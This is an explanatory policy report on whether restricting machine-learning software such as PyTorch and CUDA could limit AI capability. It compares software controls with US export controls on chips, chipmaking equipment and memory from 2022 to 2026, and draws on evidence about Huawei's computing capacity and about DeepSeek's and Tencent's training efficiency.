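# Can controlling machine-learning software limit AI capability? Export rules, platforms and open frameworks

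## What is a machine-learning framework, and what lies between it and the chip?

A machine-learning framework is a software library for defining and training AI models. The developer describes a model in Python, a general-purpose programming language, and the framework supplies the mathematical operations, does the bookkeeping that training needs, and runs the calculations on whichever chip is used. The best-known framework is PyTorch. Researchers at Meta (then Facebook) began it in 2016, and anyone may download it for free. Nearly all large AI models are built with PyTorch or one of a few rivals.

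A framework needs a compiler, libraries, a driver and firmware beneath it to run a chip. Together with the framework, these layers make up the software stack. Some developers publish the source code for their layers, while others, mostly chipmakers, keep it private. The US government already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. A government or a company might also try to limit AI progress by withholding software, but whether that would work depends heavily on the layer. The easiest way to see the layers is to follow one line of code down through them.

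### One line of code, from Python to the chip

The line `torch.matmul(A, B)` multiplies two matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Each entry of the result C is a sum of products, Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ Bₖⱼ, so multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ additions and multiplications, or two trillion when n = 10,000. Most of the arithmetic in large language models is matrix multiplication. Chipmakers build accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors, to do thousands of these sums at once.

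PyTorch first uses a component called the dispatcher to determine where to send the call. *How Does the Dispatcher Work?* (Orenstein, 2026) explains the dispatcher by building a toy version. Every grid of numbers carries a label for the device that holds it. The dispatcher reads the label and looks up the code that performs the operation on that device. A backend is the part of a framework that lets it run on one kind of chip, and a kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the chip.

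Because the backends are listed in a lookup table, a chipmaker can add a new one without rebuilding the framework. In Orenstein's toy version, the chipmaker has to write only a core set of operations, and PyTorch breaks the others down into those. For instance, it multiplies a batch of matrices by looping through single multiplications, which works but may well be slow. Huawei has used this mechanism to write torch_npu, a plug-in backend for its Ascend chips.

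During training, PyTorch also records the operation. Training changes the model's numbers in small steps that reduce its error L, and each step needs the derivative of L with respect to those numbers. For a matrix multiplication, the rules are ∂L/∂A = (∂L/∂C)Bᵀ and ∂L/∂B = Aᵀ(∂L/∂C), where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. PyTorch must therefore keep A and B until it works backwards through the model, then do two more multiplications. Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) traces the recording step for a simpler operation. A layer called autograd checks whether any input needs a derivative, creates a record that holds the inputs, and passes the call back to the dispatcher to continue towards the kernel. Getting from Python to the kernel can take more than 20 intermediate function calls, all in public code.

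On an Nvidia chip, the matrix multiplication now passes from public code to code that is not public. Carmody's *PyTorch model(x) to GPU* describes how PyTorch checks that the shapes of A and B fit, reserves memory on the chip for the result, and calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines. cuBLAS then chooses a kernel to suit the size of the matrices, according to Mochi Lab's *From Assembly to PyTorch*, and the CUDA runtime launches it. Below the runtime are the driver, through which the operating system controls the chip, and the firmware, which runs on the chip's own control processors. Nvidia's engineers tune the cuBLAS kernels for each generation of hardware, and a beginner's kernel would take many times longer to give the same answer.

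Developers can also mark a section of code for PyTorch's compiler, which processes many operations together. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes how one component, TorchDynamo, extracts a graph of the operations from the running Python program, and another, TorchInductor, optimises the graph and translates it into lower-level code. For GPUs, that code is in Triton, an open-source language and compiler from OpenAI. One benefit is fusion, in which the compiler merges two operations into a single kernel.

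This route still depends partly on Nvidia's software. TorchInductor can generate a kernel with Triton or call Nvidia's cuBLAS library, as *PyGraph* (2025) notes, and the finished program may use both. Triton's kernels also need Nvidia's driver to run on Nvidia's chips.

All of this concerns one chip, but a large training run uses thousands. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data, and then a communication library, such as Nvidia's NCCL, averages the derivatives from all the chips before the next training step. Expensive chips sit idle waiting for one another if the library is slow.

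| Layer | Example on an Nvidia chip | Who writes it | Source and licence | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | Meta and many other contributors | Public, BSD-3-Clause | Another framework, or a continuation from a copy |
| Compiler | TorchInductor, Triton | PyTorch contributors, OpenAI | Public, BSD and MIT | Google's XLA, or hand-written kernels |
| Kernel library | cuBLAS | Nvidia | Closed, Nvidia's own licence | Triton kernels; on other chips, AMD's or Huawei's libraries |
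| Communication library | NCCL | Nvidia | Public, permissive licence | AMD's RCCL, Huawei's HCCL, on their own chips |
| Runtime and driver | CUDA runtime, GPU driver | Nvidia | Mostly closed; part of the Linux driver is public | ROCm or CANN, with a change of chip |
| Firmware | GPU firmware | Nvidia | Closed | In practice nothing, on the same chip |

The lower the layer, the more its replacement involves replacing the chip as well.

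### The main frameworks and chip platforms

In 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to the PyTorch Foundation, which runs it under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source projects. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Huawei are members. Two Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon, joined the governing board in September 2026. More than 250 organisations in China contribute to the foundation's projects, according to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026). Automated testing of PyTorch alone costs more than $1.5 million a month, the PyTorch Foundation (2026) reports, and Meta and Amazon's cloud division pay the largest shares.

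Google develops two of the rivals. It released TensorFlow in 2015 and uses the newer JAX to train its Gemini models. MindSpore is Huawei's framework and works best on Ascend chips. PaddlePaddle comes from Baidu, the Chinese search company. All four are open source.

CUDA is Nvidia's proprietary platform for programming its chips, and includes a runtime, a compiler and libraries such as cuBLAS. CUDA is free for developers, which Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) describes as a way to lock in demand for Nvidia's hardware. AMD's counterpart is ROCm, which is mostly open source. Huawei's is CANN, which the company said in August 2025 it would make open source.

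### How many developers use PyTorch

PyTorch leads by most measures, though no single measure is very good. Meta (2025) put PyTorch's share at 63% of "training models" and 70% of AI research implementations. The 70% figure dates from 2024 or earlier, since PyTorch's *2024 year in review* (2024) took it from a Linux Foundation annual report. Both figures come from organisations with a stake in the project.

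Download counts are more recent. PyPI Stats' *torch* shows 57.1 million downloads of PyTorch over thirty days in spring 2026, and the same site's *Best Alternatives to torch* lists TensorFlow at 16.4 million a month, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. Automated systems that reinstall the software for every test inflate both numbers. Another counter, pepy.tech's *torch*, shows 86.8 million for PyTorch over a similar period, which is a reason to trust the ratio more than the totals.

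PyTorch has also been gaining on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. TensorFlow still leads there in the all-time count of programs that load it, but PyTorch has been overtaking it since late 2023, according to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025). One contrary result comes from IT Brand Pulse's *Brand Leader Report AI Model Development Frameworks March 2026* (2026), in which TensorFlow beat PyTorch as market leader by 37.8% of votes to 31.9%. But respondents were voting on brands, and their choice of market leader is weak evidence of which framework people use.

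Hugging Face, the company behind the largest public collection of AI models, also maintains the Transformers library, which holds standard definitions of more than 400 model designs. Users install it over 3 million times a day. In *Transformers v5* (2025), Hugging Face dropped support for TensorFlow and for Flax, a library built on JAX, and kept PyTorch as the sole backend, while still working with JAX developers on compatibility. Maintainers rarely drop code that many people depend on, so this decision is probably better evidence of which frameworks people use than any of the percentages above.

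These figures do not weight users by computing power. Google's Gemini models are among the strongest in the world and do not rely on PyTorch, so a count of developers overstates how much frontier AI depends on it.

### What an open-source licence grants

An open-source licence is a standing permission from the copyright holders to everyone. Under PyTorch's BSD-3-Clause licence, anyone may use, copy, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice and disclaimer and do not use the contributors' names to promote their own product. It has no expiry date and no list of permitted countries. JAX, TensorFlow, MindSpore and PaddlePaddle use the Apache 2.0 licence, which adds a grant of patent rights and makes the copyright permission expressly perpetual and irrevocable.

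The BSD licence's omission of the word "irrevocable" has little practical effect, though lawyers can argue about its legal consequences. Many companies and individuals hold copyright in different parts of PyTorch, so a full withdrawal would need all of them to act together, and they would then have to find the copies. PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software, holds 271.4 gigabytes of PyTorch files by its own statistics, few enough to fit on a laptop. The entire index is 43.6 terabytes, and some organisations keep a complete, regularly updated mirror of it, as PyPI Stats explains.

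The maintainers of an open project can stop publishing it or put the next version under stricter terms. Users may then start a fork, an independent continuation of the project from a copy of its code. LibreOffice began this way in 2010, when developers of the office suite OpenOffice.org broke with its owner, Oracle. A fork starts with all the old code, but not necessarily with the people who understood it or anyone to pay for testing.

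CUDA, by contrast, is proprietary. Nvidia sets the conditions for using it and releases most of the platform only as compiled programs, which outsiders can run but cannot easily modify or maintain.

### Export controls and the Entity List

An export control is a rule that requires a licence to send goods, software or technology to certain places or people, or for certain uses. In the US, the Commerce Department enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. Even sending a file abroad counts as an export under these rules.

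The department also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive items subject to the EAR unless the sender obtains a licence. Huawei has been on it since May 2019. Huawei was still able to join the PyTorch Foundation in 2023, and it helps write PyTorch, because the EAR do not cover most software that is published for anyone to download.

### Three candidates for control

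People who speak of restricting "AI software" may have any of three quite different things in mind.

Nearly every developer works directly with an open framework, such as PyTorch or JAX. The source code is public, and users, including Chinese chipmakers, already have copies. Restrictions could therefore cut off only future versions or help from the people who write the frameworks.

Proprietary chip software, of which Nvidia's CUDA is the main example, has a single owner that can refuse to supply it. But the software is made for that owner's chips. Someone without Nvidia hardware loses little if Nvidia withholds its cuBLAS library, and someone with the hardware usually already has a working copy, though Nvidia could still withhold updates.

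Distribution platforms are the services from which developers download code and models: PyPI, run by the non-profit Python Software Foundation; GitHub, which Microsoft owns and which hosts PyTorch's source code; and Hugging Face. Their operators did not write most of what they host. They can close an account or block a country's internet addresses within hours, but a block does not affect copies already hosted elsewhere.

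## What makes an input to AI controllable, and how does software compare with chips?

A control point is an input whose holder can limit what others can do by denying it to them. Training an AI model takes chips, software, data and skilled people, and some of these are much easier to withhold than others. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the inputs and concluded that computing power is the easiest to control. They judged each input by whether it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and whether only a few suppliers make it.

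### Four tests for a control point

An input is detectable if outsiders can tell who has it. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, so its owner needs a large building, heavy cooling and a big grid connection, which are hard to hide. Outsiders who find the building still cannot tell from that what the owner is training inside it.

An input is excludable if its holder can stop others from using it. Whoever has a chip can unplug it, and computing time that one user takes is not available to another. Published code and data have what Sastry and colleagues call the "copy problem". After one download, people can pass on copies at almost no cost, even if the original site deletes its own. The US government ran into this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

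To be quantifiable, an input needs a sensible unit of measurement. A regulator can count chips, look up their speed in operations per second, and write a rule based on those numbers, but an engineer's skill has no comparable unit.

Concentration makes an input easier to control because a government has fewer companies to instruct. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia designed more than 90% of data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

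These four tests cover only whether control is feasible. An input could pass them all and still be a poor control point if the target could manage without it. Sastry and colleagues argue separately that computing power is important, because models reliably improve as developers use more of it.

Computing power scored high on every test. Algorithms, a category that includes source code, scored low on detectability and excludability and medium on the other two. Sastry and colleagues did not score chipmaking equipment or split software into layers, but the same tests can be extended to both:

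| Input | Detectable? | Excludable? | Quantifiable? | Few suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | High: huge machines that need expert installation | High for new machines; installed ones keep running | High: easy to count and specify | High: ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines |
| AI chips | High in bulk: large clusters need a lot of power | High: the holder can refuse access | High: operations per second | High: Nvidia and TSMC dominate |
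| Proprietary chip software | Low: runs unseen on the user's machines | Medium: the owner can refuse updates but cannot recall copies | Low: no unit links a copy to capability | High: usually one owner per family of chips |
| Open frameworks | Low: a copy needs no contact with its developers | Low: public licence, copies everywhere | Low: one copy can serve one chip or 100,000 | Medium: few major projects, but anyone may fork them |
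| Trained weights | Low: files are easy to hide | Medium while private, because thieves may copy them; low after release | Low: file size says little about ability | High for frontier models; low after release |
| Training data | Low: easy to store and move | Medium: owners can withhold private data, but not public text | Medium: easy to count, hard to judge for quality | Low: countless sources |

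Open frameworks do worst, mainly because of excludability, since a control would fail even if only a tiny fraction of the existing copies survived. Their medium score for concentration is more debatable. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists nine companies on the PyTorch Foundation's first governing board, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. All nine are headquartered in the US, so the US government could pressure every one of them, though mainly over future versions.

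Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) reject the focus on computing power. In *Mind the Gap*, they argue that AI has no distinctive software or hardware parts that a government could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing. In their view, AI systems differ from other software in what they learn, so controls should concentrate on training data. Their argument is fair for frameworks, which scientists also use for work unrelated to frontier AI, but weaker for chips, because data-centre accelerators have measurable features that set them apart from most consumer hardware. Restricting personal data might well address their main worry, which is that such data helps armies find targets, but it would do less to limit general capability, since so much training text is public.

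### Hubs and chokepoints

Networks offer another way to think about control. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) observe that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the service that others already use. One of their main examples is SWIFT, which banks use to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

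A government with power over a hub can use it to watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. The government needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority. The US and its allies had both for SWIFT. On the internet, the US could collect a lot of information from American companies, but it lacked the institutions to make them cut other countries off. Oil has enough sellers that no single point gives control of the market.

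PyTorch, CUDA and GitHub also became hubs because developers went where other developers already were. But a developer needs GitHub only to fetch a new version or work with others, while a bank needs SWIFT for every payment it sends through the network. Being cut off from a software hub therefore does harm more slowly than exclusion from SWIFT, and the target has time to prepare.

Targets do prepare for being cut off from suppliers. Farrell and Newman note that when the US moved to do this to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, the Chinese government seems to have seriously reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips.

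### Why market share can mislead

Dallas (2024) warns in *Rethinking Export Controls* that market share, a common measure of a chokepoint's strength, can produce "mirage" chokepoints. A high share gives power only if the supply chain is linear, with each stage depending on the one before, and the target must have the final product. If companies can redesign a product or reach the same goal another way, even a 90% share may give little power.

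Dallas illustrates this with two Chinese companies. Huawei designed its own chips with American software, and SMIC manufactured chips with American machines. American technology had over 90% of the market for chip-design software, and American companies had around 90% of the market for several kinds of deposition machines, which lay thin films of material on a chip. Judging by market share, export controls should have hurt both companies about equally.

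Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, from 891 billion yuan to 636 billion, while SMIC's quarterly revenue more than doubled between late 2019 and late 2022. Dallas attributes this to the fact that a supplier can end a software licence immediately, whereas a machine already in a factory keeps working. SMIC also gained customers because other Chinese companies had lost their foreign suppliers. Over the longer term, Dallas expects the positions to reverse. Huawei can move into businesses that depend more on software, which it can write with fewer outside partners and a lot of open-source code, but SMIC's older machines will eventually reach their limit.

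The comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of losing software, because Huawei also lost access to the foreign factories that made its chips. It also sold its Honor phone brand in 2020, which would have cut its revenue anyway.

Dallas's more useful lesson for AI is that some software depends on a continuing connection to its supplier. Chip factories update the design files that go with chip-design software, sometimes monthly, and check the user's licence when they do, so a pirated copy soon produces outdated designs. PyTorch has no such check, and an old version can keep training models as long as it is compatible with the hardware.

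Android is open source, yet Dallas still considers it a very strong chokepoint. Huawei could keep using the public code, but Google had to withhold updates and its own apps, such as Maps and the Play store, which made Huawei's phones unattractive outside China. A phone is much less useful without the apps that other people write for it. AI developers also benefit from code written by others, but a finished model works equally well whether or not anyone else uses the framework that trained it. The comparison with Android therefore probably overstates how much withholding a framework would achieve.

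### Flynn's case against controlling AI software

*Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020), a February 2020 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the most direct argument against controlling frameworks. It compares general-purpose AI software to a "machinist shop", where people make specialised tools. The software does nothing useful until someone brings data and a purpose.

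Flynn thought that controls on this software would fail because the companies that write it want it to spread. Ordinary software companies often fail to stop piracy, and the owners of AI frameworks don't even try to prevent copying, since free software brings them unpaid contributions from outside developers, sales of related products, goodwill, and new hires who already know the tools. Company statements support this. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024) quotes Google's Jeff Dean hoping that outsiders would adopt and improve TensorFlow, and reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has spoken publicly about the improvements Meta received from PyTorch's users.

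Flynn argues that controls would also hurt the country that imposed them. American companies would lose outside contributors and some of the profits that pay for research, start-ups would struggle with the cost of compliance, and foreign researchers might go elsewhere. These harms are plausible, but Flynn doesn't estimate their size.

Flynn did support controls on specialised systems, such as surveillance software, whose owners have reasons to prevent copying, but considered chipmaking equipment the best target. Companies in the US, Japan and the Netherlands made about 94% of it, and a single company produced a few dozen of the most advanced lithography machines a year at $116 million each.

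Some of the brief's premises are out of date. Flynn assumed that every AI system had one narrow purpose and that training data came mostly from human labelling. A single language model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and it learns first from vast amounts of unlabelled text. Flynn would have controlled specialised systems but not general-purpose software. The most capable trained models are now general-purpose, and they are far more valuable to control than the models of 2020.

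It is less clear whether Flynn's doubts about chip controls were right. Flynn worried that restricting chips before chipmaking equipment would push China to make its own chips. Flynn's example was Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest supercomputer for two years, which China built with locally designed processors after the US blocked sales of Intel's. In October 2022 the US restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment together. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, judges that the controls worked reasonably well, but considers it inevitable that China will build its own supply and that the controls will then lose their effect. If Ball is right, Flynn was wrong about the early years but may still be proved right.

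The argument about frameworks still holds, because it depends on free copying and the companies' interests, and neither has changed. It does not fully apply to CUDA. Nvidia also wants developers to use CUDA, but only on Nvidia's chips.

### How much time a worse software stack costs

A control that fails to stop software from spreading can still slow someone down. Moving to another software stack takes time and money and reduces performance. Even maintaining a fork takes work. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) found that TensorFlow grew by about 0.5 million lines of code a year and PyTorch by 0.4 million. A team cut off from new versions would have to keep writing its own additions, though only the ones it wanted.

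A simple model shows what lost performance means for a training run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves, and it depends heavily on software. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100. At 40% utilisation, the run performs 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If worse software cuts utilisation to 30%, the total falls to about 2.3 × 10²⁵.

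The developer can make up the difference by training for longer. These are the times needed to reach 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations:

| Chips | Utilisation | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 90 |
| 10,000 | 30% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 900 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 1,200 |

The software loss adds 30 days, and a tenfold cut in chips adds 810. To cause the same delay as the chip cut, worse software would have to lower utilisation from 40% to 4%. The two losses multiply, so the same drop in utilisation adds 300 days for a developer with only 1,000 chips. Software therefore matters most to developers who are already short of hardware.

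The model leaves out a good deal, and most of the omissions make it underestimate the software loss. Engineers need time to move their code before training can start. If that takes six months, the total delay is about seven months instead of one. New software also tends to have more bugs. A crash wastes the work done since the last saved copy, and an undetected numerical error can spoil a whole training run.

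A delay also sets a developer back more when it is racing competitors. Sastry and colleagues report that the computing power used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023. At that pace, the computing power used in competitors' training runs would grow by about 12% during a 30-day delay and roughly twentyfold during an 810-day one.

Training for more days does not reduce the computing needed to run the finished model. Running models accounts for most AI computing, according to Sastry and colleagues. If utilisation also fell from 40% to 30% when running models, a company would need a third more chips to serve the same users until its software improved.

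The calculation also holds peak speed constant, which is reasonable for someone who changes frameworks and keeps the same chips. But giving up CUDA usually means giving up Nvidia's hardware too, and if the replacement chips are slower, the delay grows in proportion.

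## What have controls on chips achieved, and how does software change their effect?

The US has rewritten its restrictions on selling AI chips to China several times since October 2022, often because companies had found a legal way round them.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. Sellers needed a licence to send China any chip that equalled Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model, in both arithmetic speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which matched the arithmetic speed of the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time, but had slower connections to other chips. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) notes that BIS considered such chips "nearly comparable" for training.

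In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed, which brought the H800 under the export controls. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. In April 2025 BIS also began to require a licence for the H20, but a few months later it agreed to grant licences.

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies. Most companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026.

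In guidance issued on 13 May 2025, BIS also warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips, even outside the US, might be breaking American law, because Huawei had probably obtained them in violation of export controls. The warning may have deterred foreign buyers, but Chinese companies kept installing Ascend chips in large numbers.

In December 2025 the administration decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire attributes the decision partly to a belief that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. Supporters also argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on CUDA. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for such sales, but since 15 January 2026 it has reviewed applications case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include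 proof of sufficient supply in the US, independent testing there, and checks on customers and remote users.

The newest rule, which BIS (2026) announced on 15 November, covers chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the details. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The rule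 also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American buyers. It is already in force, though BIS is taking comments until January 2027.

The chips at issue differ greatly in peak arithmetic speed:

| Chip | Speed (H100 = 1) | Availability in China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 1, with slower connections | Needs a licence since October 2023 |
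| Nvidia H20 | About 0.15 | Needs a licence since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1, with faster memory | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 2.5 | Blocked |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 0.76 | Domestic |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | About 0.5 | Domestic; Huawei's main chip for 2026 |

### Evidence that the controls bind

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that it holds 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together equal about 81,000 H100s on paper. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's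 Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity.

The estimate has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range would be only about 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

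Huawei's total output is also small. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year. The full report from Epoch AI gives figures of 1.5 million Huawei chips, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and 5.9 million Nvidia chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that keep an accelerator supplied with data. The US restricted its export to China in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of this year's Ascend chips will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and about 510,000 will rely on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile will probably run out this year.

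Forecasters have tended to underestimate how many chips Huawei can make. In December 2025, McGuire assumed a figure of 800,000 for that year, which was deliberately aggressive and double the highest public estimate. Nine months later, Epoch AI arrived at the same number. McGuire's broader conclusion still holds, because even 800,000 chips would have given Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power. Huawei also seems to have no chips to spare. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had put off its expansion abroad.

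These shortages come mostly from the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory rather than those on finished chips. But the two sets of controls depend on each other, because refusing to sell Nvidia's chips would achieve little if Huawei could make enough good ones.

Chinese AI companies' own plans are more direct evidence. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Unnamed people gave this forecast a week after the remote-access rule took effect. Z.AI is already late with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, but one of the newspaper's sources blamed this partly on American companies' defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's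 answers). The same source thought the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

### How chips get through

The largest leaks in the controls have often been legal sales. IFP, a Washington think tank, reported that three Chinese companies had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion. Together, these chips would have matched the arithmetic speed of roughly 200,000 H100s, more than twice the capacity of Horinger. The H20 also runs finished models better than its arithmetic speed suggests, because that work depends heavily on memory, which Nvidia did not cut back.

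Licences for H200 chips could add to China's computing power. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China, cites reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could receive over 400,000 of these chips. They would provide nearly half as much computing power as all the chips Huawei produces this year.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The committee describes reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was using about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. On paper, these equal 90,000 H100s, which is more computing power than Huawei has in its flagship data centre. The committee complained that no rule restricted such access, which was largely true until November 2026. ByteDance's cluster would be more than a hundred times the new limit.

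A customer might try to evade the remote-access rule by renting a few hundred chips at each of many sites. That could work for running models, but it is harder for a large training run, because the chips must exchange data constantly and the rule adds together data centres that operate as one. Hidden ownership is probably a bigger weakness, because the rule depends on the seller knowing who will use the chips.

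Smuggling is harder to measure. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips through a front company, in at least 21 shipments via Singapore and Malaysia. A much larger diversion involved unfinished chips. TSMC made nearly three million pieces of silicon for a Chinese designer, Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei for its Ascend processors. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

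### How software gets more from the same chips

Better software can reduce the arithmetic a model needs or let a training run use more of a chip's speed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did both with its V3 model. According to its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips for a total of 2.8 million chip-hours. It put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and leaving out earlier research and experiments.

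One method is to use less precise numbers. Scientists traditionally use 64 bits for each number, and AI developers long used 32, but neural networks can work with fewer. Shorter numbers take up less memory, move between chips faster and need less circuitry to multiply. Most developers had already moved to a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which covers the same range as 32-bit numbers with fewer digits of precision. DeepSeek went further and did most of V3's matrix multiplications in 8 bits, which doubles the H800's peak speed, while keeping the more sensitive steps at higher precision. In its tests, the model's training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

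V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model. Parts of the network are divided into many smaller networks, called experts, and the model sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens:

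6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Using all 671 billion of V3's parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as much arithmetic. The real saving is smaller, because a conventional model could probably match V3 with far fewer parameters.

In this design, the experts sit on different chips, so the chips must constantly send each other data, and Nvidia had slowed these transfers in the H800. DeepSeek found that communication between machines took about as long as calculation. Doing both at once could roughly halve the time for each step, because the step would take only as long as the slower of the two. To overlap them, DeepSeek split each batch of data into pieces so that the chips could calculate with one piece while sending another, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

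The main training run took 2.66 million chip-hours, which by the utilisation formula is about 35% of the H800's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That is close to what developers get from chips with full-speed connections, though V3's 8-bit calculations slightly inflate the figure. DeepSeek had largely made up for the slower connections that Nvidia gave the H800 to satisfy the 2022 rule.

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examines a harder case, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which the company said it had trained on H20s. Hunyuan-Large is also a mixture of experts and uses bfloat16. Tencent trained it with DeepSpeed, a free Microsoft library that divides a model and the records kept during training among many chips, so that no chip has to hold a full copy. The H20 made this easier because it has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the usual 80 for an H100.

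Gupta and colleagues also searched Tencent's published code for evidence of the hardware. The code used Nvidia's communication library, bfloat16, and a form of direct communication that Nvidia supports only on data-centre chips. This rules out AMD's chips, older Nvidia models and gaming cards, but it is consistent with an A100 or H100 as well as an H20, so the claim about the H20 depends on Tencent's own statement.

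Their paper also puts the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's. That estimate is far too high for training, because McGuire's figures imply that it takes more than six H20s to match one H100's arithmetic. Tencent showed that a company could train a good model on the permitted chips, but Gupta and colleagues do not report how many chips it used or for how long, so their study cannot show that this was cheap.

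Recent examples are harder to interpret. In November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American systems in July 2026 with comparatively little computing power. But *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports allegations that Moonshot had extracted capabilities from American models and used restricted Nvidia hardware. If the allegations are true, efficient software explains less of K3's performance than it first appeared to.

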